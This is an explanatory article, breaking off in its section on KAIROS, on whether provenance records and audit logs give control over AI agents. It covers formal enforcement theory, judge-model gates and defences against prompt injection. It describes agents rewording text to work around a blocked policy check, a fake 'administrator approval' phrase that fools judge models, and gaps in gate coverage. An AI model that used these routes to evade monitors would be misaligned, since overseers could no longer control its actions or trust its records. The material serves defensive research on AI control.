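# Provenance records and the control of AI systems: where auditability ends and control begins

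## What provenance records are, and what control would require

A provenance record identifies the model, inputs, tools, permissions and earlier steps that led to an AI system's output or action. Control over the system is the power to prevent an action, stop it under way, correct its effects or steer what the system does next. People began to discuss the two together as AI agents spread. These are AI models connected to software tools, so they can send messages, delete files, make payments or run code as well as produce text. Companies and regulators ask for records of what agents do, and often hope that the records will keep the agents under control. Whether records can do that is disputed, and the answer depends largely on what happens between the writing of an entry and the point when the action can no longer be undone.

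### One email and its log

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's agent that looks up customer records, calls an outside service, and then writes and sends an email for its human operator. A day later the recipient complains that the email revealed information that should have stayed inside the company.

Suppose this agent ran with a good log and no other safeguard. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists what such a log should hold: the instruction and authority behind each call, the tool's inputs and outputs, the chain of delegation, the result of any policy check, and links to earlier steps. The entries might look like this, with invented customers and times.

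| Time | Entry | What someone could still have changed |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | Request: the operator asks for a reply to customer A. Agent version, credentials, permission to read customer records and send mail | Everything |
| 09:00:03 | Tool call: search of customer records by surname. Result: the files of customers A and B | What the agent does with B's file |
| 09:00:06 | Tool call: A's order number to an outside delivery service. Result: a delivery date | The email, though the order number has left the company |
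| 09:00:14 | Draft: full text, with links to both files and the delivery date | The text, the addressee, whether to send at all |
| 09:00:15 | Policy check: no matching rule for outgoing mail, no approval needed | The same, for one more second |
| 09:00:16 | Tool call: email to customer A. Result: the mail server accepts it | Nothing about this email |
| Next day, 11:20 | Complaint from A: the email contains B's home address | The warning to B, the search, the rules for later emails |

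The log recorded the cause of the leak at 09:00:03 and the draft containing the leak at 09:00:14. Anyone who read the draft and had a way to hold the email would have had two seconds to stop it. Nobody was reading, and a log cannot hold a message. A day later, an investigator could use the log to find that a search by surname had returned two files. The investigator could then warn B, make the search depend on a customer number, and add a rule for outgoing mail. Without the log entries, the company might just as easily have blamed the operator.

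An effect's point of irreversibility is the moment after which nobody can withhold or undo it. The email reaches that point at 09:00:16, ten seconds after the order number does. A single run can therefore have several such points, and the effect that causes the complaint need not be the first to become irreversible.

Nian and colleagues extend their example to a case where the agent first tries to send a different email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent then rewords the text and gets a human's approval. If the log held only the database query and the sending of the final email, an auditor could not tell an ordinary run from one in which the agent had worked around a rule.

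### Records, logs and auditability

*PROV DM*, a data standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), defines provenance as a record of the people, institutions, entities and activities involved in producing or influencing a thing. For agents, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes the trace, which is the raw material of a run (instructions, retrieved documents, tool calls, messages), from provenance, which is the typed links between these items. It also distinguishes influence from support. A tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. The link from B's file to the draft is an influence of this kind. It shows that the file contributed to the email, but not whether the agent had any good reason to use it.

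An audit log is a time-ordered record of events that someone keeps so that others can check them later. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities. Its definition of an *audit trail*, a term people often swap with audit log, also requires the record to be sufficient to reconstruct a sequence of events from inception to result. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes more sharply between logging, which serves developers, and audit, which produces evidence for an auditor, regulator or incident responder, possibly long after the event. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) would give each kind of reader a separate view; an affected person such as B would see the action that involved her, its claimed basis, the responsible provider and the remedy.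 Even if all of this is done well, the records may not reach anyone in time to hold an email before it is sent.

Auditability is a property of a whole system. A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence to establish what it did, whether that broke a rule and who was responsible. Nian and colleagues propose a five-part test for auditability. They distinguish it from accountability, the state in which an auditor can reach a verdict and assign responsibility, and from auditing, the work of reaching that state.

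Provenance can also mean records of training data (where a model's texts and images came from, and under what licence) and the watermarks or signed labels that show how a picture was made. Both are separate from the records discussed here. A training-data record might help explain why a model tends to over-share, but it doesn't record what the system did at 09:00:03.

### Control and its four powers

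Auditors use "control" for almost any measure against a risk, including a log. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026), on the security of a widely used open-source agent, calls auditability "primarily a detective and accountability control", a complement to preventive measures such as giving the agent only the permissions its task needs. Engineers use the word more narrowly. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), an international specification, defines control as monitoring a system's output, comparing it with the expected output and taking corrective action when the two differ. It explicitly distinguishes this meaning from the organisational one.

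The specification requires a controllable system to represent its state to a controller and to accept and execute the controller's instructions. A provenance record can help represent the system's state, but it does not make the system obey. ISO/IEC also defines an "out of control state" as an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions. This definition does not require the system to be unobserved, so an agent could be out of control even if its log is flawless.

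The four powers in control, which are preventing, stopping, correcting and steering, depend on records to very different degrees. Preventing the leak required holding the email before 09:00:16. A monitor, meaning any program or person that watches a system's actions, could have seen the draft, but only a gate, a monitor that must approve an action before it happens, could have held it. Stopping matters when harm is spread over time. If the agent had been emailing four hundred customers one by one, someone who read the log after the second email could have spared most of the rest. Correction depends on where the effect occurred. Engineers can use records to return a company's own database to an earlier state, which they call a rollback, and they could not repair it without those records, but nobody can roll back a stranger's inbox. Steering means changing the permissions, instructions or rules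 for the next run. Logs are most useful here, because nobody can fix the search without knowing that it returned two files.

### Six conditions

Between a record and any of these powers stand six conditions.

1. The log captures the event. An entry that a database query took place, without the query's terms or the returned data, would have missed B's file altogether.
2. The record is true and complete. An agent's account of itself may differ from what it did, and *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which interceptors outside the agent capture tool calls, shell commands and file changes, and a separate program scores how well the agent's own files match them. A tamper-evident log, which exposes any later change to an entry, protects a true record but cannot make a false one true.
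3. Someone or something reads the record in time.
4. A person or program with authority decides what to do about it. An analyst who may only open a ticket does not meet this condition.
5. The decision can block or stop the action. Theorists separate controllable actions, which a given monitor can prevent, from only-observable actions, which it can merely see. An article published by ISACA, the professional association of information-systems auditors, describes the practical version: companies can score risks and detect anomalies, yet the workflow proceeds because no enforcement point sits in the live path.
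6. Someone can repair the effect.

Not every form of control requires all the conditions. Prevention and stopping require the first five. Correction doesn't require the fifth if the sixth is met. Steering can still work when both are unmet for the current action, as long as the decision takes effect before the next action.

"In time" has a fairly exact meaning. The time to intervene runs from the start of a harmful action until someone or something stops it, and has three parts:

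T = t(read) + t(decide) + t(act)

Prevention requires T to be shorter than the time between the start of the action and the point where it becomes irreversible. Counting from the draft, that time was two seconds, while the reading alone took more than twenty-six hours. A better log would not by itself have shortened the delay, which lay with the reader.

### Two positions

Many writers on agents hold that good records eventually lead to control. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) describes journals that record an agent's inputs, reasoning traces and actions, along with human approvals and overrides. The organisation uses these journals to find the point of failure, correct it and make a repeat less likely. *Right to History* (2026) finds that engineers have built a policy layer for agents but neglected the evidence layer, so people cannot prove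 to a third party what an agent did or verify that it stayed within its authority.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, take this furthest. They want records from which one can compute each party's share of a harm, starting from its causal contribution:

κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ]

Here ω is the harm, τ is the run as it happened, and τ₋ₚ is the same run with party p's relevant decisions removed or neutralised. In a made-up example, the leak has a probability of 0.9 in the actual run and 0.2 without the careless search setting, so the team behind that setting contributed 0.7. Each party is responsible for harms it could reasonably have foreseen, in proportion to its contribution, and any remaining share falls on the institutions that could have closed the gap.

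The argument for deterrence follows from this. The firm that tests how an agent's components behave together pays for the testing, but everybody benefits, so without a duty to produce such attribution each firm does best by investing nothing. Hu and colleagues admit that κ is a theoretical anchor that nobody observes directly. They also admit that without the ability to intercept a run, provenance "reduces to a forensic instrument", which is more damaging to the case for relying on records alone.

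The ISACA article takes the opposing position that proof is retrospective, and that a system is governed only when something can allow, constrain, stop or escalate an action before it does damage. It presents no data to support this argument. Fatmi (2026), a vendor of such a mechanism, says more bluntly in *Faramesh* that observability systems record effects after execution and cannot prevent them.

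In Fatmi's worked example, an agent proposes to send an email. The gate converts the proposal to a standard form, computes its fingerprint, checks the current policy and system state, and returns "defer", which means a human must approve. It then writes a record with the fingerprint, the policy version, a digest of the system state, the decision, the time and a link to the previous record. The mail tool accepts only a signed permit for that fingerprint. The provenance record therefore exists before the action, and the control comes from the mail tool requiring a permit. The median decision took 2.24 milliseconds on one workstation, which would fit easily into the two seconds of the customer email.

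The paper calls the gate non-bypassable but reports 99.93 per cent coverage of execution attempts in normal running in its benchmark. Fatmi attributes the remainder to deliberate faults and malformed requests in the test. The design also does not judge whether an action is sensible, so without a rule about other customers' addresses, B's address would go out with a valid permit.

Nian and colleagues argue that one need not choose between logging and blocking, since a blocked action still needs an explanation and an allowed one still needs a trace. Their evidence is a firewall for tool calls that stopped all 48 attacks in a curated set, wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls, added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds and produced signed records as it ran. They built the firewall themselves and have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system. Still, the result makes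 it hard to argue that logging and blocking compete for the same limited time.

The remaining disagreement is about whether people will have a chance to correct the system after a first harm. Accountability and learning can only improve later emails, so relying on them requires that the first harm be tolerable. A gate can stop a harmful email before it is sent, but only if someone foresaw the problem and wrote a rule for it, and much of that foresight comes from old logs. How much control records provide therefore depends on how often harms repeat, how bad the first one is, and whether anyone reads the log before the next one.

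### What the evidence can answer

A formal proof can show that no monitor of a given type will prevent a given type of action, however good its records, but only under assumptions that a real deployment may not meet. In experiments with agents, researchers can vary the record and keep everything else fixed, but the tasks are made up. Court findings and tests of logs are mainly evidence about the second condition, whether the record is true and complete.

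Field studies of audits come closest to testing deterrence directly, since they can measure whether people behave differently when they expect someone to check. But they study people and organisations, and an AI agent has no licence or salary to lose. Accident investigations trace in detail how a recorded warning failed to inform a decision, but they mostly cover cases that ended badly, so they don't show how often warnings succeed. Stock markets offer a rarer comparison, because rules for recording trades and rules for blocking them operate there side by side, at machine speed. The AI incidents of 2026 involve the right kind of system, but much of what the public knows about them comes from the companies that ran the agents. Statutes and product documentation establish what legislators require and what vendors provide, but not whether these measures work.

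## Formal results: what a system that watches can prevent

Mathematicians have known since about 1960 that a person can know everything about a system and still be unable to steer it. The result comes from control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines and processes on course. Rudolf Kalman described a system by its state, a list of numbers that changes over time, and defined two properties. A system is observable if someone can work out its state by recording its outputs for a finite time. It is controllable if someone can bring it from any state to any other in a finite time by choosing its inputs. Gilbert (1963) noted that the two definitions look similar, but a system can have either property without the other.

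For a linear system that moves in steps, with state x, input u and output y, the equations are:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

y(t) = C x(t)

Lall's Stanford lecture *Kalman canonical form* uses two matrices to test whether such a system is observable and whether it is controllable. If the state has n numbers, the observability matrix stacks the rows C, CA and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹, and the controllability matrix places the columns B, AB and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B side by side. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. The system is observable exactly when the observability matrix has rank n, and controllable exactly when the controllability matrix does. The textbook chapter *Controllability and Observability* explains that, by the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, any further rows in the observability matrix are combinations of the rows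 already there, so a longer record can't make an unobservable system observable.

Here is a system with two quantities:

A = diag(1.2, 0.5), B = (0, 1), C = (1, 1)

In a system with two quantities, the first grows by 20 per cent at each step and the second halves. The controller can add to or subtract from only the second, and the record shows only their sum. The observability matrix has the rows (1, 1) and (1.2, 0.5), so its rank is 2 and the system is observable. The controllability matrix has the columns (0, 1) and (0, 0.5), so its rank is 1 and the system is not controllable.

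Suppose the quantities start at 10 and 4 and nobody intervenes. The record shows 14, and one step later it shows 12 + 2 = 14 again. Those two readings give the first quantity's starting value, since (14 − 0.5 × 14) / 0.7 = 10. An observer can then predict the first quantity exactly: 12, 14.4, 17.28, and about 62 after ten steps. No input can change these values, because the entry in B that would apply it to the first quantity is zero. The controller could keep the recorded sum at 14 indefinitely by driving the second quantity down as the first one rises.

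Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, also proved that the relation between inputs and outputs determines only the part of a linear system that is both observable and controllable. This limits what anyone can learn about a system by testing it. If an engineer starts the example at zero, tries different inputs and records the responses, the growing quantity never appears in them.

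The example refutes only the general claim that full knowledge of a system brings control over it, and one counterexample is enough to do that. It does not model an AI agent, which is not a linear system and for which nobody can write down the matrices A and B.

Agents produce separate events, such as a tool call or a reply, and in the 1980s Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed a control theory for systems of this kind. They divided events into those that a supervisor can disable and those that it cannot. Write L for all the sequences that the system could produce, K for the permitted ones together with their beginnings, and Σᵤ for the uncontrollable events. A supervisor can keep the system within K only if

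KΣᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K

The condition is that, after any permitted history, no uncontrollable event that could come next leads outside the permitted set. Where the condition fails, the supervisor may still be able to enforce a stricter rule. Suppose an agent pays bills from an account that must not fall below zero, and the bank may take a single fee of 10 at any time. The supervisor can't refuse the fee, but until the bank has taken it, the supervisor can block any payment that would leave less than 10 in the account. It has to act before the dangerous event, while an action it can control is still pending.

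### Monitors that can only stop a program

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and terminate the program when the next step would break the rule. Firewalls and most operating-system protections are monitors of this kind. The monitor sees only the current run, so whether a run complies with the rule cannot depend on other runs. The monitor also cannot see future steps, so it must reject a run that is in breach now, even if a later step would have corrected the breach, and it must do so after finitely many steps.

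Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties. A safety property forbids some bad event, and every run that violates it reaches a point after which no continuation could comply. Schneider proved that a monitor of this class can enforce only safety properties.

Schneider's standard example is a rule that a program may not send anything after it has read a file. The monitor only needs to store whether a file read has happened, which is the smallest possible provenance record. This rule would have stopped the leak in the previous section's customer email, because the agent had read two customers' files before it tried to send. It would also have stopped every correct reply, since the agent has to look a customer up before it can answer. Schneider points out that enforcing a stricter rule always enforces the looser one too, but blocks some legitimate runs, and that the strictest rule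 permits nothing.

A more precise rule would say that B's file must not influence an email to A, but no monitor of this class can enforce that exactly. Whether information flows in a given run depends on what would have happened in other runs, and the monitor has only one. The responsibility measure κ of Hu and colleagues also depends on a second run, because it compares the actual run with one in which a party's decisions are missing. An investigator can therefore estimate influence afterwards by rerunning the agent, while a monitor needs a cruder rule, such as refusing any email to A once B's file has entered the run.

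Rules that require something to happen eventually also fall outside the class. The rule "every customer gets an answer at some point" is never broken at any particular moment, because the answer might still come.

A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. A monitor can easily detect a wait that exceeds the limit, but it cannot prevent one, because time keeps passing after the program is halted. If the limit is a number of program steps instead, the monitor can enforce it, because a halted program takes no more steps.

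### Actions that a monitor can see but not stop

In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) turned this observation about time into a general theory based on their distinction between controllable and only-observable actions. Before each action, the monitor checks whether the history plus the new action would comply with the policy. The monitor ends the run if a controllable action would break the policy, but if an only-observable action breaks it, the monitor detects the violation and the run continues.

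The test system has five actions: tick (one unit of time passes), fail, login, request and deliver. Tick and fail are only-observable. A monitor cannot stop time, and if it could prevent failures, a rule about what follows them would be unnecessary.

A monitor can enforce a policy that forbids any login for 3 time units after a failure. It counts clock ticks after the failure and blocks logins until the 3 units have passed. The monitor can't control failures or the clock, but it doesn't need to, because only a login can violate the policy.

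The other policy requires a delivery within 3 time units of every request, as long as the system keeps running. No monitor can enforce it. After a request and three ticks, a delivery could still arrive in time, so the run complies. The monitor has to let it continue, because a proper enforcement mechanism may not cut off compliant runs. If the next event is a fourth tick, it breaks the policy, and the monitor cannot block it.

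Basin and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a policy if and only if three conditions hold:

1. Every violating run has a beginning that no continuation can repair and that does not end in an only-observable action.
2. An algorithm can decide whether a given beginning still belongs to some compliant run.
3. The system complies before it has done anything.

The login policy meets the first condition because its violations end in a login, but the delivery policy does not, because its violations end in a tick. A better log could not help, since the monitor in this model already has the complete history, in the right order and without delay.

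For an agent, the login policy might become "after a failed payment, do not retry for three minutes". A gate in front of the payment tool can enforce that. The delivery policy might become "when a customer cancels an order, stop the shipment within three minutes". A gate can't enforce that, because it can only refuse actions the agent proposes. If the agent did nothing, the log would only record when the deadline passed.

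Whether a monitor can block an action depends on where the monitor sits. In an example from Basin and colleagues, most subsystems can see when an administrator assigns roles and permissions but can't block the change, although they can permit or deny other actions in response. Similarly, a gate inside a company's mail server can block emails that leave through that server, but not a message that the agent types into a web form.

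Another of their examples is a rollback policy, which requires the system to undo its actions in reverse order after a failure before it continues. A monitor can enforce this policy if it can prevent failures, but not if failures are only-observable. For example, the system might perform two actions, fail, undo the second action, and then fail again before undoing the first. The second failure violates the policy, and the monitor could not have prevented it. An operator with a full record of an agent's changes can therefore attempt a rollback, but no monitor can guarantee that the system will finish it before another failure occurs.

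Basin and colleagues give an algorithm that decides in advance whether a monitor can enforce a given policy, and they show how to build the monitor if so. The algorithm works for policies that a machine with finitely many states can recognise. No general algorithm exists for policies that need an unlimited stack of memory, such as the undo rule.

### Holding actions back

A monitor that can do more than halt the program might enforce more policies. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can also suppress a single action while the program continues, or insert actions of their own. The paper calls a monitor with both powers an edit automaton and requires it to be sound, meaning that every action it outputs obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of runs that already obey the policy.

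For a program whose behaviour is otherwise unrestricted, an edit automaton that must pass on each acceptable action immediately enforces exactly the safety properties. A monitor that can only halt the program enforces the same properties, so the additional powers add nothing in this case. If the monitor may hold actions and release them later, it can enforce any policy that it can check on finite runs. It withholds all actions until the run so far complies, then releases them together.

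Ligatti and colleagues illustrate this with a market where customers must pay for the apples they take. If a customer pays first, the monitor holds the payment and lets the customer keep browsing. Once the customer takes the number of apples paid for, the monitor lets both actions through together. If a customer takes apples without paying straight away, the monitor issues a warning and aborts, and nobody outside sees the taking. A monitor that could only suppress actions, or only insert them, could not do this.

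A monitor can pretend that an action has happened and decide later whether to allow it, but only while nothing outside the monitor has to respond. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) quotes a warning from Ligatti's group that a monitor can't pretend to have sent an email, wait for the reply, check what the program does with the reply, and then decide not to send the email. Many of an agent's actions have the same problem, because the agent chooses its next step based on the result of the previous one.

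Khoury and Hallé therefore sort actions by two separate powers, blocking an action and performing it.

| Kind of action | Can the monitor block it? | Can the monitor perform it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Yes | Yes | Opening a file |
| Suppressible | Yes | No | Sending an email |
| Insertable | No | Yes | Adding a delay before a request |
| Observable | No | No | A tick of the clock |

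This makes some deadlines enforceable. If the monitor can stop a shipment itself, and a duplicate instruction to stop does no harm, it can issue the instruction shortly before the three minutes run out. To do so, it needs the credentials and competence to do part of the agent's job. A deadline for answering an email is harder to enforce, because a monitor usually can't write a good reply, even if it can hold a bad one.

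Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies the theory to AI agents whose actions cannot be undone. Ray considers a gate that can allow a proposed action, block it or replace it with another. The central theorem assumes that the gate gets perfect answers to every factual question its rules are allowed to depend on. Even then, the gate can enforce a policy if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate's type of memory can recognise compliant histories. Letting the gate replace actions or decide at random doesn't enlarge the class of enforceable policies.

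An edit automaton can enforce the policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", but Ray's gate cannot. Suppose the agent proposes a payment. If the gate blocks it, it interferes with a compliant run in which the confirmation would have come next. If the gate allows it, the money is gone and the confirmation may never come. An edit automaton avoids this problem by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives. Ray notes that this presumes someone can delay the action and issue it later, a power that an irreversible commitment removes.

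The theorem assumes a fixed policy, but in practice a company can often change the policy to "no payment without a prior confirmation", which is a safety property that a gate can easily enforce. Some payments will then go out late. An hour's delay is usually acceptable for a supplier's invoice but not for a bid in an auction.

Ray also shows that the rule language needs limits. If rules can use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero, no program can decide in general whether a given rule set will ever block anything. Counters that only go up, each compared with a fixed number, avoid this problem and are enough for spending caps, quotas and a ban on sending after a user withdraws access.

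### Judges that make mistakes

A gate can check a spending cap by arithmetic. Another of Ray's policies forbids emailing personal data to anyone not on an approved list, and deciding whether a text contains personal data takes judgement. In a deployed agent, a second AI model usually makes that judgement, and it is sometimes wrong.

Some of these errors come from missing information. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) describes an agent that helps a woman, Oma, renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The successful check is still in the agent's context, but it applies to a draft that no longer exists. Alglave and Cousot prove that a guard can accept exactly the right cases only if its observations distinguish every pair of situations that require opposite decisions. If the guard's input looks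 the same before and after Oma's edit, the guard must either reject valid applications or accept stale ones.

Provenance records can contribute directly to prevention here. Ray took 123 task plans from AgentDojo, a set of tests for tool-using agents, and presented the final tool call of each in two versions. The action and the instruction behind it were identical, but the instruction came from the user in one version and from the output of an untrusted tool in the other. Without the source, a judge can do no better than chance. With it, a judge model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised version as more suspicious in 96.7 per cent of pairs. The figure was 56.1 per cent for a model with 3 billion parameters and 50 per cent for one with half a billion. The record made a good decision possible, but only the largest of the three judges could make much use of it. These were constructed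 pairs, and Ray does not present the figures as accuracy in deployment.

The information available to a judge limits how accurately it can separate violations from harmless actions. A judge usually gives each action a score, and the gate blocks actions above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the gate miss fewer violations but block more harmless actions. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to show that each rate of missed violations has a minimum possible rate of false blocks. No combination of judges using the same information can achieve a lower rate. Better information can lower this minimum but cannot raise it.

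How severe the trade-off is depends on how rare violations are. Suppose an agent performs 10,000 actions, of which 10 are violations. A very good judge might miss 5 per cent of the violations and raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of the harmless actions.

| | Number | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Harmless actions | 9,990 | 99.9 | 9,890.1 |
| Total | 10,000 | 109.4 | 9,890.6 |

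The gate catches 9 or 10 of the violations among about 109 blocks, so fewer than one block in eleven is justified. A person who reviews the blocks will see mostly harmless actions and may start to approve them without much thought. If misses are independent, the chance that the gate catches all ten violations is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Reducing false alarms to 0.1 per cent would cut the total to about 19 or 20 blocks, half of them justified, but the gate would not catch any more violations.

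Real judges did much worse in Ray's tests. Ray had 23 judges score 132 instructions, including 35 violations (goals that an attacker might inject). Ray then set each judge's blocking threshold by a method that guarantees that the average miss rate won't exceed a chosen maximum. With the maximum at 5 per cent, every judge had to block everything. Much of this was due to the small sample, because the method used only half of the 35 violations, too few to guarantee 5 per cent even for a perfect judge. With the maximum at 10 per cent, Gemma-2-9B, one of the better judges, missed 1 per cent of violations but blocked 78 per cent of harmless instructions.

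An attacker can also manipulate the judge. Without changing the item being judged, Ray added a 16-token phrase to the judge's input that claimed an administrator had already given approval. At a fixed threshold, the miss rates of 8 of the 11 judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. With the smallest of these increases, the hypothetical judge above would miss an average of about 2.5 of the ten violations instead of about 0.5. A false entry in the provenance record is enough to cause this, so any weakness in the record also weakens a gate that relies on it.

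Blocking also changes what the agent does next, so an operator cannot work out how much a gate must block to be safe from the logs of ungated runs and the judge's scores. Ray proves this with two imaginary agents that behave identically when there is no gate. Each sometimes commits a violation at its first step and never at its second. When a gate blocks the first step, one agent gives up, and the other sometimes proposes a new violation. To let no violations through, the gate has to keep blocking the agent that persists, but it can be less strict with the one that gives up. Because the two agents have the same ungated logs and scores, the operator has to run the agent with the gate on to find out how much blocking it needs.

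Ray tested judge models as gates on an agent built on a 7-billion-parameter model, with 949 runs per condition. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded. With the 3-billion-parameter judge as the gate, only 4 succeeded, but the gate blocked 78 per cent of all tool calls, and the agent's task completion rate fell from 25.4 to 18.0 per cent. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the gate intervened in 12 per cent of calls and 30 attacks succeeded, a reduction that could be due to chance.

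In a separate comparison of 389 matched tasks, the gate with the larger judge prevented 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, while 22 attacks succeeded only when it was present. Ray takes these new attacks as proof that gates change what the agent does. That conclusion assumes the agent would otherwise have acted the same way in both runs, but even as rough counts, these figures suggest that the number of blocked attacks can greatly overstate a gate's benefit.

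### What the proofs take for granted

All of these theorems assume that every relevant action passes through the monitor. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some buried deep inside it, and that a rule against sending works only if it covers them all. An agent that can write and run code can create new ways. At 99.93 per cent coverage, Fatmi's gate would miss about 7 execution attempts in 10,000. The risk would be tiny next to the judge's errors if the misses were random, but an agent or attacker trying to get around the gate would look for such gaps.

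The proofs also need a monitor that the program can't tamper with and a record that matches events. Alglave and Cousot state the second requirement explicitly. Their guarantee that guarded runs obey the policy holds only if each event record agrees with what the component actually returned. The guarantee covers only the steps that the system controls, so Oma can still edit her form at any time.

The theorems also start from an exact statement of what is forbidden, which most organisations don't have. Ray's rule about personal data, which seems to be the kind of rule the company in the customer email was missing, probably wouldn't have stopped that email. The agent's task was to write to customer A, so A would probably have been on the list of approved recipients. The email with B's address would then have complied with the rule, and even a flawless gate would have released it.

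The proofs also do not establish how many of a deployed agent's actions are controllable, or how long people will tolerate delays and false blocks before they switch the gate off. Ray's main theorem leaves out the time a block takes and the retries that follow. It extends to a gate that passes doubtful actions to a human, provided the human always returns a safe action. Ray makes no claim about people who sometimes approve an unsafe one.

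## Experiments with AI agents in which the record decides what happens next

Ray's paired task plans showed that a judge who knows where an instruction came from can make decisions that a judge who sees only the action cannot. Engineers have built several systems on this idea. Each keeps a provenance record while the agent works, and a gate checks the record before an action takes effect. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists recording an action for later judgement and gating it beforehand as separate categories of research, but the systems described here do both.

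Common products already have a place for such a gate. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists blocking hooks in OpenClaw, Cursor, Claude Code, LangChain and CrewAI that pause each tool call until a policy check returns an answer. The hook is part of the software around the model, so text that misleads the model into requesting a tool call does not bypass the check. The main threat in the experiments below is prompt injection, in which an attacker places an instruction in a web page, file or email that the agent will read. This can mislead the model because it reads instructions and data in one stream.

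### A gate that reads the call

Aegis is the tool-call firewall, mentioned in the first section, that Nian and colleagues use as evidence. It extracts all the text from a proposed call's arguments, scans it for signs of risk, applies the configured policies and then allows the call, blocks it or passes it to a human reviewer. It works with 14 agent frameworks. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, with one call in a hundred delayed by more than 23.1 milliseconds. These delays are short compared with the seconds a model takes to answer.

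The delay is the most solid result for Aegis, because it comes from 1,000 consecutive interceptions. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks, but that is a much weaker test. Even with a random sample of all the attacks Aegis will ever face, a perfect score on 48 would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. These attacks were a curated set covering seven known categories, so the score mostly shows that the rules work on the kinds of attack they were designed to stop. The harmless calls were routine too: database queries, file reads, requests to outside services and text processing. Aegis raised six false alarms in 500 such calls, a rate that would produce 120 in 10,000.

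Aegis signs a record of every decision, but bases those decisions mainly on the content of the call. It would have had difficulty with the customer email because B's home address looks no different from A's. To tell them apart, a gate needs information about which file each address came from.

### Labels that travel with the data

A provenance label is attached to a piece of data and follows it through each step, whereas an ordinary permission, such as permission to send mail, belongs to a user or a tool. The theory goes back to Dorothy Denning's work in the 1970s. Most systems use two labels. The integrity label records whether a value comes from a trusted source, and the confidentiality label records how sensitive it is or who may read it. When a program combines two values, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind, so combining trusted and untrusted values gives an untrusted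 value, and combining public and sensitive data gives sensitive data.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, brought this method to language-model agents. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later system built on it, describes how it works:

1. A planning model receives only the user's request, which the system trusts, and writes a short program with the steps of the task.
2. An interpreter runs the program. Only the interpreter can call tools.
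3. Where the program needs a fact from an email or web page, a second model reads the text and returns the fact as structured data. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter attaches two labels to every value: the sources it came from and the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny".

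The plan exists before the agent reads anything from outside, so an email cannot add a step. The email could still supply a bad value for a planned step, such as a false recipient, which the labels are meant to catch.

In the customer email, B's file would name B and the company's staff as permitted readers, and A's file would name A and the staff. The label on a draft based on both files would list only the readers they have in common, the staff. The mail policy would deny the call because the recipient, A, is not on that list. The approved-recipient rule in the previous section could not have blocked this email, because A was a legitimate recipient. However, the label is cautious, so the policy would also block a draft that used B's file but contained nothing about B.

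This caution makes labels nearly useless for an ordinary agent, in which one model reads everything and also chooses the next step. After the model has read one untrusted document, anything it writes might depend on that document. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such checks, concludes that a simple tool-calling agent cannot make meaningful use of a label-checking mail function, because the check would always fail. In a harmless case from *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026), an agent fetches a paper and tries to append a summary to a local file, as the user asked, but the system denies the write.

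CaMeL avoids the problem by separating planning from reading, but it has to decide the plan before the task begins, so it suits tasks like "find the invoice and pay it" better than tasks like "find out why the server is slow". It also uses about 2.8 times as many input tokens (the units of text a model processes) as an ordinary agent.

The tracking also has gaps. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, reports two that Garby and colleagues found. First, CaMeL can miss the influence of untrusted data when a program leaves a value unchanged. Suppose a program marks an order as urgent only if an email asks for it. An unmarked order then depends on the email too, but CaMeL can still label it as trusted. Second, repeated failures in CaMeL's retry loop can reveal information about the data that caused them. The multi-agent version inherits the first gap. It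 also lets untrusted data choose between branches already in the plan, so an outsider who cannot add a step may still influence which permitted step the agent takes.

Wang and colleagues mention two later systems: Fides, which enforces confidentiality and integrity labels throughout an agent's run, and Agent-Sentry, which checks whether untrusted sources have influenced the sensitive arguments of a tool call.

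### KAIROS: waiting until the last reversible moment

CaMeL has to decide whether to allow an action when the agent proposes it. Hempel and colleagues argue that this is often too early, because legitimate work and the start of an attack can look the same. Their monitor can postpone the decision until just before the action becomes irreversible.

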